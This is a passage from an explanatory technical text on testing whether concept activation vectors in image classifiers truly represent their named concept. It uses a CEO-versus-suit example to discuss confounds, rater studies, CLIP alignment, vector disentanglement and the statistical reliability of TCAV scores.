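The process usually starts from random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, changes all the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeats this many times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

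Kim and colleagues used a version of this technique called DeepDream. Their vectors for corgis and knitted textures produced recognisable corgis and knitting. The picture for a zebra vector also contained water, trees and grass, presumably because photographs of zebras usually do. The zebra picture is the more useful example because it shows surroundings that the vector's name doesn't include.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the same thing for other objects. Their standard vectors produced images of boats with water, cars with roads, and horses with grass or hay. Vectors fitted to the objects' outlines produced less of this background.

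These pictures show the vector only indirectly. Without restrictions, the process often produces fine patterns that score highly but look like noise to a person. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore rotated, rescaled and cropped the picture at random after each step, which favours patterns that survive such changes. They also cite a 2021 study by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, in which synthetic pictures helped people understand a network little more than natural ones did. In a 2023 study they cite, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks process synthetic and natural pictures differently.

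Newer methods use image generators to get more realistic pictures. *DEXTER* (2025) leaves the generator Stable Diffusion unchanged and adjusts the text prompt until the resulting picture strongly activates chosen units of a classifier. One could replace the units with a CEO vector, but the pictures would also reflect the generator's biases. If the vector responded only to lapels, Stable Diffusion would probably show them on a man, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the vector represents men.

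*FeatInv* (2025) starts from an existing photograph instead. It reduces a concept's strength in the activations to 25%, then uses a generator to turn both the original and the changed activations into pictures. It uses the same random numbers for each, so the differences between the pictures should come mostly from the concept. If this removed the tie from an executive's portrait but left the face alone, that would be clear evidence that the vector is about clothes. No change to the picture could show as clearly that the vector is about the job, because editing a photograph can't alter a person's job.

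### Raters who do not know the concept

Someone who knows that a list comes from a CEO vector will readily see pinstripes as business clothes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. They point out that researchers scrutinise vectors discovered by an algorithm, because those have no name at first, but rarely question vectors they have named themselves.

One remedy is to hide the concept's name from participants. In *Concept Retrieval* (2025), participants see a set of retrieved pictures and judge how far the pictures share a common concept. They then see another picture and decide whether it fully, partly or not at all contains the concept they identified. This picture may be the one the search started from, a random one, or one with the same objects in a different arrangement. Answers about the random pictures show how often people find a concept that isn't there.

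To check the CEO vector, one group of raters could look at the ten pictures of stripes it ranks highest, without being told how the pictures were chosen, and say what they have in common. A second group would do the same with the top ten for a random vector, drawn from the same collection. If most people in the first group wrote "business suits" and nobody in the second did, the vector would clearly have something to do with suits. Testing whether it has anything to do with chief executives would require a different collection, because raters could connect stripes to a job title only through clothes.

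### Counting hits in the top k

If the pictures have reliable labels, the analyst can measure the quality of the ranking instead of judging it by eye. One measure is precision at $k$, the share of the top $k$ pictures that belong to the concept. Suppose 40 of 200 portraits from company staff pages show chief executives, and 12 of the 20 portraits ranked highest by the CEO vector are among them. Precision at 20 is then 60%, compared with 20% on average for a random order.

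As with the pinstripes, a random order is too easy a standard. The analyst should also sort the portraits by, say, 99 random vectors. If 4 of them put at least 12 chief executives in the top 20, a meaningless vector has about a (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 5%, chance of doing so. Comparing the CEO vector with a suit vector is even more important. If the suit vector puts 11 chief executives in the top 20, sorting by the CEO vector adds hardly anything that a suit vector would miss.

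Recent papers use similar counts but get the labels in different ways. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) measures precision and recall on collections that people have already annotated, and treats these annotations as a substitute for new raters. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) has a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, grade how strongly each retrieved picture expresses the concept. The average grade for the top $k$ is:

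$$A=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in\text{top }k}\text{sim}(x,c)$$

$\text{sim}(x,c)$ is the score, between 0 and 1, that the model gives picture $x$ for concept $c$. For artificial pictures of shapes, the paper replaces these scores with the correct answers, which are known exactly.

Using a model to grade images is convenient for visible concepts but unsuitable for CEO. Like ImageNet's crowd workers, the model can only judge whether someone looks like a CEO, so a vector for expensive suits could easily pass. The labels for CEO have to come from records of who holds the job.

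### Reading the vector in words

CLIP, the model that learns by matching pictures to captions, makes it possible to compare a vector with words as well as with pictures. CLIP represents both in one space, so a photograph of a dog lands close to the text "a photo of a dog". Other classifiers have no such connection to text, but *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) found that a simple linear map can often supply one. The map takes a network's activations $f(x)$ for a picture and predicts CLIP's activations $g(x)$ for the same picture:

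$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \|W^{\top}f(x)+b-g(x)\|^2$$

Moayeri and colleagues fitted this map on ImageNet's training pictures, using each network's last layer before the class scores. They could then sort pictures by any phrase without collecting examples of it. When they sorted ImageNet by "red food", American lobster was among the highest-ranked classes, and the lowest-ranked lobster pictures showed uncooked lobsters.

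With this method, vision transformers that had learned from ImageNet's pictures without labels sorted them into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. Another test ranked pictures by each of 28 visible attributes. On average, a picture with the attribute ranked above one without it about 80% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The method did much worse on handwritten digits and house numbers, where most of the networks were only slightly better than guessing. CLIP provides a text vector for any phrase, including "a photo of the digit 7", whether or not the other network can tell a 7 from a 1. A text vector for "CEO" is therefore no evidence that GoogLeNet represents the idea.

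The linear map might also work in the opposite direction, from CLIP's text vector into the other network's activations, which would produce an ordinary concept vector from a phrase alone. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues describe this approach in *Text2Concept*, a shorter workshop paper, but found it less effective.

*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) avoids translating between the two spaces. Its language-guided vectors learn from CLIP's scores on a shared pool of pictures $R$:

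$$\min_v\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\left(\cos(v,f(x))-s(x)\right)^2$$

Here $s(x)$ is CLIP's score for how well picture $x$ matches a description of the concept. Huang and colleagues tested the method on 468 visible concepts and nine networks, with 1,000 pictures in the pool and 10 positive and 10 negative examples per concept. On ResNet-18, a small classifier, ordinary vectors had an average held-out accuracy of 68.9%. Adding CLIP's raw scores lowered this to 67.2%, because the two models' cosines have different averages and spreads. Rescaling the scores to correct for these differences raised accuracy to 74.9%, and two further refinements raised it to 77.5%.

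Although this method is more accurate on visible concepts, it is not a good way to obtain a CEO vector. Half of the pool is the pictures that CLIP matches most closely to the description, so the vector would reflect the appearance CLIP associates with CEOs. The method is more useful as a second source to compare with the analyst's own photographs, although close agreement might only mean that both reflect the same stereotype.

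### From the vector back to words

An analyst can instead look for words that describe a vector. Moayeri and colleagues tried this with the vectors that three networks use to compute their class scores. They mapped each vector into CLIP's space and used GPT-2, an early language model, to find one word for it. Two crowd workers then saw each word next to pictures of the corresponding class and judged how well it fitted.

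| Network | Word related to the pictures | Word names the main object | Workers agree on the exact answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin (a transformer) | 94.5% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 71.4% | 56.9% |
| DINO (a transformer trained without labels) | 92.2% | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The results in the first column are weaker evidence than they look, because "related" is an undemanding standard and the study did not measure how often workers would accept a word taken from a different class. In about one case in ten, the word named something that merely accompanies the main object, such as "freeway" for a water tower. The most relevant example for CEO is "bridegroom", which is also a role that a person holds. The words for the three networks' bridegroom vectors were "wedding", "wedding" and "flower". Even though these vectors had labelled bridegrooms to learn from, the words described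 the occasion rather than the man.

*Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) sorts pictures by how well they match a vector, then uses CLIP to find which of 20,000 common words fit the top 100 as a group. In a test with ten vectors, one for each class in a small image collection, the words were suitable for nine. The exception was "frog", for which the first word was "mating" and "frog" came fifth. For "ship", all five top words were about sailing, which Schmalwasser and colleagues take as a sign that the method can detect a bias in the pictures.

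They also found that giving CLIP only the part of each picture that best matches the vector can help. They trained a network on dark cats and light dogs, so that it could learn to rely on colour. For one vector important for "cat", CLIP's first word was "nightlife" when it processed whole pictures and "darkness" when it processed the best-matching parts. For a CEO vector, whole photographs might produce "businessman" and the best-matching parts "necktie". "Necktie" would be more informative, because CLIP could easily produce "businessman" from a necktie, an office and a face even if the vector responded only to the necktie.

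## Separating the intended idea from what appears alongside it

Suppose a CEO vector has passed every check so far. It classifies new photographs from the same source with 93% accuracy, ranks pinstripes above other stripes, and yields the word "businessman" when translated with CLIP. A vector for suits could pass the same checks, because the job and the clothes nearly always appear together in the pictures behind them. Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding random pictures makes the vector more stable, but nearly all the CEO pictures would still show suits.

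The same thing happens in networks that must predict a list of concepts before they predict a class. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) point out in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* that such a network can score well on one concept by using a correlated one as a proxy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a remedy called counterfactual data, in which only the concept changes, such as a picture edited to turn a dog into a cat. Editing a photograph can't change a person's job, so an analyst has to look for photographs of CEOs without suits or of people in suits who aren't CEOs.

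### A two-by-two test

The analyst collects four groups of portraits, showing chief executives in suits, chief executives without suits, other employees in suits, and other employees without suits. The groups should be as alike as possible in age, gender, pose and background, and none of the portraits can have been used to fit the vector $v$. The analyst then computes the projection $h\cdot v$ for each portrait and averages it within each group. The numbers below are invented.

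| | In a suit | Not in a suit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Other employee | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The effect of the suit is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the job is the average difference between the rows:

$$\text{suit}=\frac{(2.1-0.3)+(2.0-0.2)}{2}=1.8,\qquad \text{CEO}=\frac{(2.1-2.0)+(0.3-0.2)}{2}=0.1$$

This vector responds 18 times as strongly to the suit as to the job, yet it would do very well in an ordinary test. If 28 of 30 CEO pictures and 2 of 30 other pictures show suits, the average projection is 1.98 for the CEO pictures and 0.32 for the others. Suits account for 1.56 of the 1.66 difference, and the job accounts for the remaining 0.10.

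Even the CEO effect of 0.10 might be noise. If projections within each group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each group has $n$ portraits, the standard error of the effect is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 25 portraits per group, the standard error is 0.1, as large as the effect. The analyst would need about 200 portraits per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and portraits of chief executives without suits will probably be the hardest to find.

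The difference between executives and their colleagues may also depend on whether they wear suits. Suppose executives in suits averaged 2.6 and colleagues in suits 2.0, while both groups averaged 0.2 without suits. The vector would then separate the groups only when they wear suits, which suggests that it responds to more expensive suits. A difference both with and without suits would be better evidence that the vector represents the job, although it could still come from something the analyst didn't match between the groups, such as grey hair.

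### Red triangles and moles

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this kind of entanglement with pictures they could control completely. Each picture in their artificial dataset, Elements, contains four shapes that vary in colour, texture, brightness, size and position. They trained small networks to recognise combinations such as "striped triangles", and made three versions of the data to see how the vectors for "red" and "triangle" would change:

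| Rule for the pictures | Cosine between "red" and "triangle" |
| --- | --- |
| Every combination is equally likely | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red, but they can have other colours | Slightly positive |
| All triangles are red, and nothing else is | Almost as high as between two "red" vectors |

The overlap could come from the network, the example pictures, or both. Nicolson and colleagues used the same combinations in the example pictures as in the training pictures, so in the last version a folder of red shapes and a folder of triangles would both contain only red triangles. A folder of CEO pictures full of suits has a similar problem, whatever the network has learned.

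They also found negative cosines between the vectors for concepts that exclude each other. The vector for "red" partly meant "not blue" and "not green". A CEO vector could similarly include the absence of overalls or a chef's hat. Entanglement can also distort estimates of which concepts the network uses. In the second version, "red" seemed to matter for recognising striped triangles, even though the network recognised them in all 2,374 test pictures that contained them.

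Nicolson and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed vectors for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 pictures for each. With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature. But with these negatives, vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures", and zero or less with every other feature.

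Nicolson and colleagues conclude that these vectors do not represent the concepts they are named after, and suspect that the shared negative examples made the vectors for opposite concepts similar. Both vectors contrast visible blood vessels with none, so they may also be similar because both mostly represent blood vessels. Vectors for "CEO" and "clerk" could be similar for the same reason if the analyst contrasts both with landscapes.

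To check a CEO vector, an analyst can compute its cosine with vectors for "suit", "tie" and "man", each with its own negatives. Noise lowers these cosines. For difference-of-means vectors, the analyst can correct for this by using $r$, the cosine expected between two vectors for the same concept from separate sets of pictures:

$$\text{corrected cosine}=\frac{\cos(v_{\text{CEO}},v_{\text{suit}})}{\sqrt{r_{\text{CEO}}\,r_{\text{suit}}}}$$

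If the measured cosine is 0.5 and both values of $r$ are 0.57, the corrected cosine is 0.88. The CEO vector would then be nearly a suit vector, despite the moderate measured cosine. A low cosine doesn't rule out a confound, because a vector can respond to suits through other correlated activations. The two-by-two test measures that response directly.

### Different layers and different positions

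A confound can also change from one layer to the next. Vectors from two layers have different entries, so their cosine means nothing. Nicolson and colleagues instead ask whether the vectors have the same effect on the network. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activations $a$ into the later layer's. Two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every picture:

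$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

This condition is very strict. Many networks include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output of this step by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single $v_2$ can match both changes. For smooth functions, Nicolson and colleagues prove that the condition holds only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with every step of $v_1$. They consider this unlikely in practice.

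They also measured the mismatch for the "striped" vector in ResNet-50. It was smaller than for random vectors, but it didn't disappear even when they adjusted the later vector to minimise it. They suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept. Pictures generated from "car" vectors showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones.

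Almost any nonlinear network will produce this kind of inconsistency, so it isn't evidence that a vector is wrong, but it does mean that a two-by-two result from one layer may not hold in another. A CEO vector from an early layer might respond to dark cloth, and one from a later layer to lapels. Nicolson and colleagues also tested 96 concept-class pairs to see whether moving along the concept's vector tends to raise or lower the class score. In about 14% of the pairs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

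Vectors can depend on position too. At each position $p$, the length of the vector's entries over the channels $c$ indicates how much that position could matter:

$$S_p=\sqrt{\sum_c v_{c,p}^2}$$

When Nicolson and colleagues used example pictures with stripes only at the edges, the resulting concept vector had its largest values at the edges. When the stripes could be anywhere, the average map over 30 vectors was even, but each vector's own map was uneven in a way that changed with the random pictures used for comparison. An analyst should therefore average the maps of several CEO vectors before concluding that they concentrate on the place where ties usually are.

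Randomly flipping the example pictures can make a concept vector depend less on position, and it raised the accuracy of the "dark borders" vector in the melanoma example. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that averaging each channel over all positions made the vectors for "building" much less likely to rely on the upper corners. Neither method would stop a CEO vector from relying on ties, because both reduce only the dependence on position.

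Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors at several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected cosines, and mapping how each vector depends on position. These checks are useful for CEO, but a vector for suits could pass them all. It would probably be close to "manager" and far from "chef", as one would expect of a CEO vector.

### Pictures from another source

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how a concept vector changes when its example pictures come from a different collection. Using a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they computed two vectors for each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "bag", one from pictures in ADE20k and one from pictures in Pascal.

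Each set of vectors worked well on its own collection, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from differences between the collections, such as how common each concept is. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k's. Noise in fitting the vectors could also lower the cosines. Comparing vectors fitted on two halves of the same collection would show how much of the disagreement comes from changing collections.

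Other kinds of explanation also changed with the image collection. When Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 of the network's units after the objects they responded to, 60 got very different names with ADE20k than with Pascal. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. In another test, they looked for the objects that best predicted when the network would answer "hockey arena". With ADE20k these included a grandstand and an ice rink, and with Pascal they were a plaything and a road.

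One recommendation is to choose concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. Kim and colleagues followed this pattern when they used ImageNet photographs for CEO. But such pictures may share the training data's confounds, so the analyst also needs a source of pictures in which those confounds are absent or reversed.

For instance, the analyst could fit the vector to American stock photographs and test it on staff portraits from a country where executives and employees wear similar traditional dress. If accuracy falls to 50%, the vector probably relied on Western business clothes. The network might also represent the new portraits poorly in general, which the analyst can check by testing a vector for something unrelated, such as glasses. High accuracy on portraits from another country would not rule out reliance on clothes if executives there wear suits and their employees don't.

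A source that reverses the confound, such as a hotel chain whose founder wears a polo shirt while the receptionists wear suits, is even more revealing. With the invented projections above and a standard deviation of 0.5, the vector would rank a CEO without a suit above a suited employee in fewer than 1% of pairs. A vector that represented the job would still rank the CEO higher.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question the assumption that a network recognises simple concepts first and uses them to recognise classes. They compared how well classifiers ranked pictures for each concept and each class, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the classes, which were kinds of place. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that best explained it scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet").

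The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while only a linear classifier on another network's activations was trained to recognise the concepts. However, using activations from a network trained on places made no significant difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. "CEO" is almost certainly harder to learn than "suit", so it would be a poor explanation of GoogLeNet's score for "suit".

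### What a direction contains

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, separate two questions that a single accuracy figure mixes together. Containment is about whether the chosen directions hold all the information about a concept, and disentanglement is about whether they are free of other concepts. They tested their four measures on text and speech, but the measures also apply to images. For a CEO vector, with suits as the other concept, they would be:

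| Measure | What the analyst tests | Good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retention | Accuracy for CEO, using only the projection onto the vector | High |
| Leakage | Accuracy for CEO after removing that direction from the activations | Low |
| Purity | Errors about suits, using only the projection | Many |
| Interference | Errors about suits after removing the direction | Few |

The analyst compares each result with the accuracy achieved using the full activations and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Naowarat and colleagues use separate data for finding the directions, fitting the classifiers and testing them.

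In the invented two-by-two example, with equal groups and a standard deviation of 0.5, retention would be only about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier using the same projection would be wrong about suits only 4% of the time, compared with 50% for a pure CEO vector. By these measures, the vector contains nearly all the information about suits but almost none about CEOs.

Naowarat and colleagues studied activations from BERT, an older language model, on short biographies labelled with 28 professions and two genders. A direction found by logistic regression predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy, but after they removed it, a new classifier still reached 98.7%. LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, found another direction that also gave 99.3%, and removing it lowered accuracy to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% for guessing. BERT therefore represents gender in more than one direction,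 and high accuracy doesn't make any of them the direction for gender.

Their results for professions are closer to the CEO problem. A classifier could predict gender with 73% accuracy from the directions that LEACE found for profession, and removing those directions raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Removing the gender direction hardly affected professions. Naowarat and colleagues explain that one direction is unlikely to overlap much with others in such a large space. Low interference is therefore weak evidence that a single CEO vector is separate from other concepts, and purity is more informative.

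### Projecting out suits, ties and men

An analyst who finds suits in a CEO vector can try to subtract them. If $v$ and $s$ are the CEO and suit vectors, both of length 1, the remainder is:

$$r=v-(v\cdot s)\,s$$

To separate "car" from what appears alongside it, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted a second vector to pictures without cars that their classifier had wrongly accepted as showing cars. They then subtracted from the "car" vector the part it shared with this second vector. A picture generated from the original "car" vector showed vegetation and road, which were much less prominent in a picture generated from the vector that remained.

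Subtracting several vectors one after another can bring back part of an earlier one. Suppose $v$ has a cosine of 0.8 with "suit" and 0.6 with "tie", and these two have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. If the analyst removes "suit" and then "tie", the remainder has a projection of −0.1 on "suit" instead of 0. The solution is to remove them together. With the vectors for "suit", "tie" and "man" as the columns of a matrix $S$:

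$$r=v-S(S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}v$$

With only "suit" and "tie" in the matrix, this leaves 55% of the CEO vector's length, some or all of which may be noise.

It also matters how the suit vector $s$ is computed. If $s$ is the difference of means between pictures with and without suits, both groups have the same average projection onto the remainder, at least for those pictures. This isn't guaranteed if $s$ comes from a classifier's weights. The BERT results fit this. Removing the logistic regression direction left gender almost fully readable, but a method that amounts to removing the difference of means when there are two groups lowered accuracy to 58.6%, the same as LEACE.

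Even LEACE can fail on new examples. Naowarat and colleagues used it to remove the identities of 40 speakers from a speech model's activations. When they found the directions with one group of speakers and tested them on another, a classifier still identified the speaker 54.4% of the time. When they used the same recordings to find the directions and fit the classifier, accuracy was 2.7%, the level of guessing. To check whether suits are gone, an analyst should therefore test with people and suits that were not used to compute the suit vector.

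Subtraction can also remove part of the intended concept. Suppose a layer's first activation represents suits and its second represents what distinguishes chief executives. The CEO vector is (1, 1) because the folder mixes the two equally. Removing the pure suit direction, (1, 0), correctly leaves (0, 1).

Now suppose that many of the people in the suit pictures are also chief executives, so that the suit vector comes out as (1, 0.5). Removing it leaves:

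$$(1,1)-1.2\,(1,0.5)=(-0.2,\ 0.4)$$

More than half of the CEO component is gone, and the suit component is now negative, so the remaining vector would score a chief executive higher in a T-shirt than in a suit. The analyst can avoid this by computing the suit vector from pairs of pictures that show the same person with and without a suit.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to separate many concepts at once. They used photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes, including "necktie", "beard" and "young". Attributes that often occur together had similar vectors. Erogullari and colleagues refitted all the vectors with a penalty for any cosine other than zero:

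$$\text{loss}=\text{error in fitting the concepts}+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)^2$$

With a moderate $\alpha$, the vectors became almost perpendicular and, on average, detected their concepts about as accurately as before. The change in accuracy varied by concept, with "pale skin" improving and "young" losing the most. With a very large $\alpha$, the vectors were perpendicular but no longer represented their concepts well.

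Erogullari and colleagues also added the "necktie" vector to the activations of an image generator. The original vector added a necktie along with a moustache or glasses, while the refitted one added a necktie with much less change to the rest of the image. This is encouraging for a CEO vector, since neckties are one of its likely confounds. But the result is easier to check for "necktie" than for "CEO", because anyone can see whether a picture contains a necktie.

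Making concept vectors perpendicular does not always make them more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues say that "blue" and "sky" should not be treated as independent, because the sky is often blue. A sky vector with no blue in it would miss part of what makes a photograph of the sky recognisable. If "CEO" means the job, clothes are incidental and the analyst can remove them from the vector. If it means looking like a CEO, formal clothes may be part of the concept. The analyst should choose between these meanings before looking at what is left, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever gives the better result.

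Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that subtraction is useful only if it works better than refitting with harder negatives, which for CEO would be people in suits who aren't CEOs. Refitting doesn't need a suit vector, which might itself be contaminated. With either method, the analyst should repeat the two-by-two test afterwards. The suit effect should be close to zero, and the CEO effect should still be larger than in an untrained copy of the network.

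### When nothing in the picture identifies the job

All these tests assume that a photograph contains some sign of who the chief executive is. Let $x$ be a picture and $m$ everything the analyst has matched, such as clothes, setting, age and gender. If matched pictures of executives and other employees have the same distribution, then for any number $g(x)$ that anyone computes from the picture:

$$p(x\mid\text{CEO},m)=p(x\mid\text{other},m)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathbb{E}[g(x)\mid\text{CEO},m]=\mathbb{E}[g(x)\mid\text{other},m]$$

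A layer's activations depend only on the picture, and so does their projection onto a vector. If the condition holds, the CEO effect in the two-by-two test is zero for any vector in any network. A larger network or a better method of fitting the vector can't recover information that isn't in the picture.

Human raters can help test whether chief executives look different from their colleagues when clothes and setting are the same. The analyst shows raters 200 pairs of pictures matched in this way, each with one chief executive and one colleague, and asks which is the executive. Raters who guessed would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of such tests. If people who know what executives look like still score around 50%, the pictures probably contain no visible sign of the job, and no vector computed from them can be expected to find one.

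This isn't quite proof, because a network might detect differences that people overlook. Executives' portraits may be sharper, for instance, because better photographers took them. Sharpness would then be another confound to match, since a network that detects it isn't necessarily recognizing the job.

Famous faces are a more serious exception. CLIP may have been trained on captions that name particular executives, and could then recognise them in any clothes, but this wouldn't help it identify an unfamiliar chief executive. The analyst can rule this out by using people who were appointed after the model was trained. Photographs of the same people shortly before and after their appointment would be better still, because the face stays the same while the job changes.

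If the CEO vector still doesn't distinguish executives from other formally dressed office workers in these tests, one conclusion is that it is mislabelled. It should be called something like "person in formal clothes in an office", because it would miss a chief executive in a jumper and include a clerk in a suit. Nicolson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their melanoma vectors. This conclusion is right for an audit, where a reader would take "CEO" to mean people who run companies.

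The other conclusion is that the visual stereotype is all a network trained only on pictures can learn about "CEO". On this view, the vector is a valid representation of the idea, as a flaming face is of anger, because it captures the idea in the only form pictures can convey. This is reasonable for someone searching a photo library for pictures that suggest a CEO, but it changes the claim from "is a CEO" to "looks like a CEO".

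The weaker claim still needs a test, since the vector might represent only one part of the stereotype. Raters who don't know anyone's job could score new portraits for how much each person looks like a CEO. If the vector's projections follow these ratings even among people in similar clothes, it is fair to call the vector "looks like a CEO". It would be more accurate to call it "suit" if the projections follow the ratings only when some people wear suits and others don't.

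## Whether the network's predictions depend on the vector

The tests so far don't show whether the network uses the CEO vector's direction when it classifies a picture. GoogLeNet has no "CEO" score, so the analyst has to check whether the score for one of its labels, such as "suit", changes as the activations move along the vector.

Kim and colleagues measure this with a derivative. Let $h=f_l(x)$ be the activations of picture $x$ at the chosen layer, $v$ the concept vector with length 1, and $g_k$ the rest of the network, which turns these activations into the score for label $k$. The conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes as the activations start to move along $v$:

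$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g_k(h+\epsilon v)-g_k(h)}{\epsilon}=\nabla g_k(h)\cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla g_k(h)$ lists how fast the score rises with each activation. In the earlier example of a layer with one activation for parallel lines and one for green, suppose the "zebra" score is twice the first activation minus half the second. The gradient is (2, −0.5), so the sensitivity along the difference of means, (1, 0), is 2. Along the SVM's vector, (0.89, 0.45), the sensitivity is about 1.6, because that vector includes some green, which lowers the score.

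The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") summarises a whole class. It is the share of the pictures with label $k$, written $X_k$, whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_k=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S_k(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose four pictures of suits have sensitivities of 0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and 2.0 to the CEO vector. Two of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which normally means no consistent effect. Yet the average sensitivity is 0.55, because the positive effects are much larger than the negative ones. Conversely, four sensitivities of 0.01 would give the maximum score of 1.0. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities and that one could use a measure of size instead. Reporting both the score and a measure of size makes sense.

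A positive sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that the label becomes more probable. Suppose "suit" and "Windsor tie" have equal scores for a picture and no other label comes close. If a step along the CEO vector raises the score for "suit" by 1 and the score for "Windsor tie" by 2, the probability of "suit" falls from 50% to 27%.

The sensitivity can also depend on how the analyst fitted the vector. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, stripes moved the activations along (1, 0), but the best classifier's weights were (1, −1). If a class score equals the second activation, stripes have no effect on it, and the sensitivity along (1, 0) is correctly zero. Along the classifier's vector, scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is −0.71, so an analyst using that vector would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the score.

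### Ruling out scores that arise by chance

A meaningless vector can get a high TCAV score. GoogLeNet averages its final activations over all positions and takes a weighted sum for each label, so at that layer the gradient for a label is the same for every picture. All pictures of suits then have the same sensitivity to a given vector, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and a random vector scores 1 about half the time.

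Kim and colleagues noticed the problem in 2017, when they often got fairly high scores even with both sets of pictures drawn at random. So they computed 50 to 100 vectors for "striped", each with different random negatives, and compared their average score with that of random vectors. In the 2018 version, they typically refitted each vector 500 times and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5.

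These tests revealed some false positives. In 2017 a vector for lace-like textures seemed important for "zebra", but its scores did not differ reliably from those of random vectors. In 2018 a vector for "dotted" had a high score for zebras at some layers, but the test ruled it out for the same reason.

A concept that passes the test affects the class score consistently when the random pictures change, but passing doesn't show which idea the vector represents. If every picture in the CEO folder shows a suit, all 500 vectors will partly represent suits, and they may all raise the "suit" score for that reason.

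Passing can be even weaker evidence than this, because the 500 vectors share one concept set. Consider a folder of random pictures with no theme, and a layer where the gradient $w$ is the same for every picture. With difference-of-means vectors, the sensitivity in run $j$ has the same sign as:

$$w\cdot\bar h_{\text{concept}}-w\cdot\bar h_{\text{negative},\,j}$$

The first term is the same in every run, so most runs score 1 if it happens to be high and 0 if it happens to be low. When both sets have the same number of pictures, the average over many runs is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, the t-test rejects 0.5 whenever the average is below about 0.45 or above about 0.55, so roughly 90% of folders without a theme would pass.

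This is an extreme case, and the proportion will differ in middle layers, where the gradient varies between pictures. But the runs are never as independent as the t-test assumes. A safer test treats each folder as a single observation. The analyst makes, say, 99 folders of random pictures, fits a vector to each folder as many times as to the CEO folder, and checks where the CEO folder's average ranks among theirs.

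### Scores that stay unstable

Using more random pictures makes the vector more stable, but not necessarily the TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of each picture's sensitivity falls in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures, while the variance of the score often levels off. They attribute the levelling off to pictures whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign.

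Suppose that 50 of 100 pictures of suits have clearly positive sensitivities, 30 have clearly negative ones, and the other 20 are borderline and tend to change sign together. The score will jump between 0.5 and 0.7 even when the vector barely moves. The sign of a sensitivity never settles if the sensitivity converges to exactly zero. If it converges to a small nonzero number, the sign will eventually settle, but this may take far more random pictures than an analyst would normally use.

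For the textures "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50, the curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted imply the following standard deviations for the score, at the same layer as in the earlier comparison of vectors:

| Method | 50 random pictures | 300 random pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Logistic regression | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| SVM | 0.058 | 0.056 |

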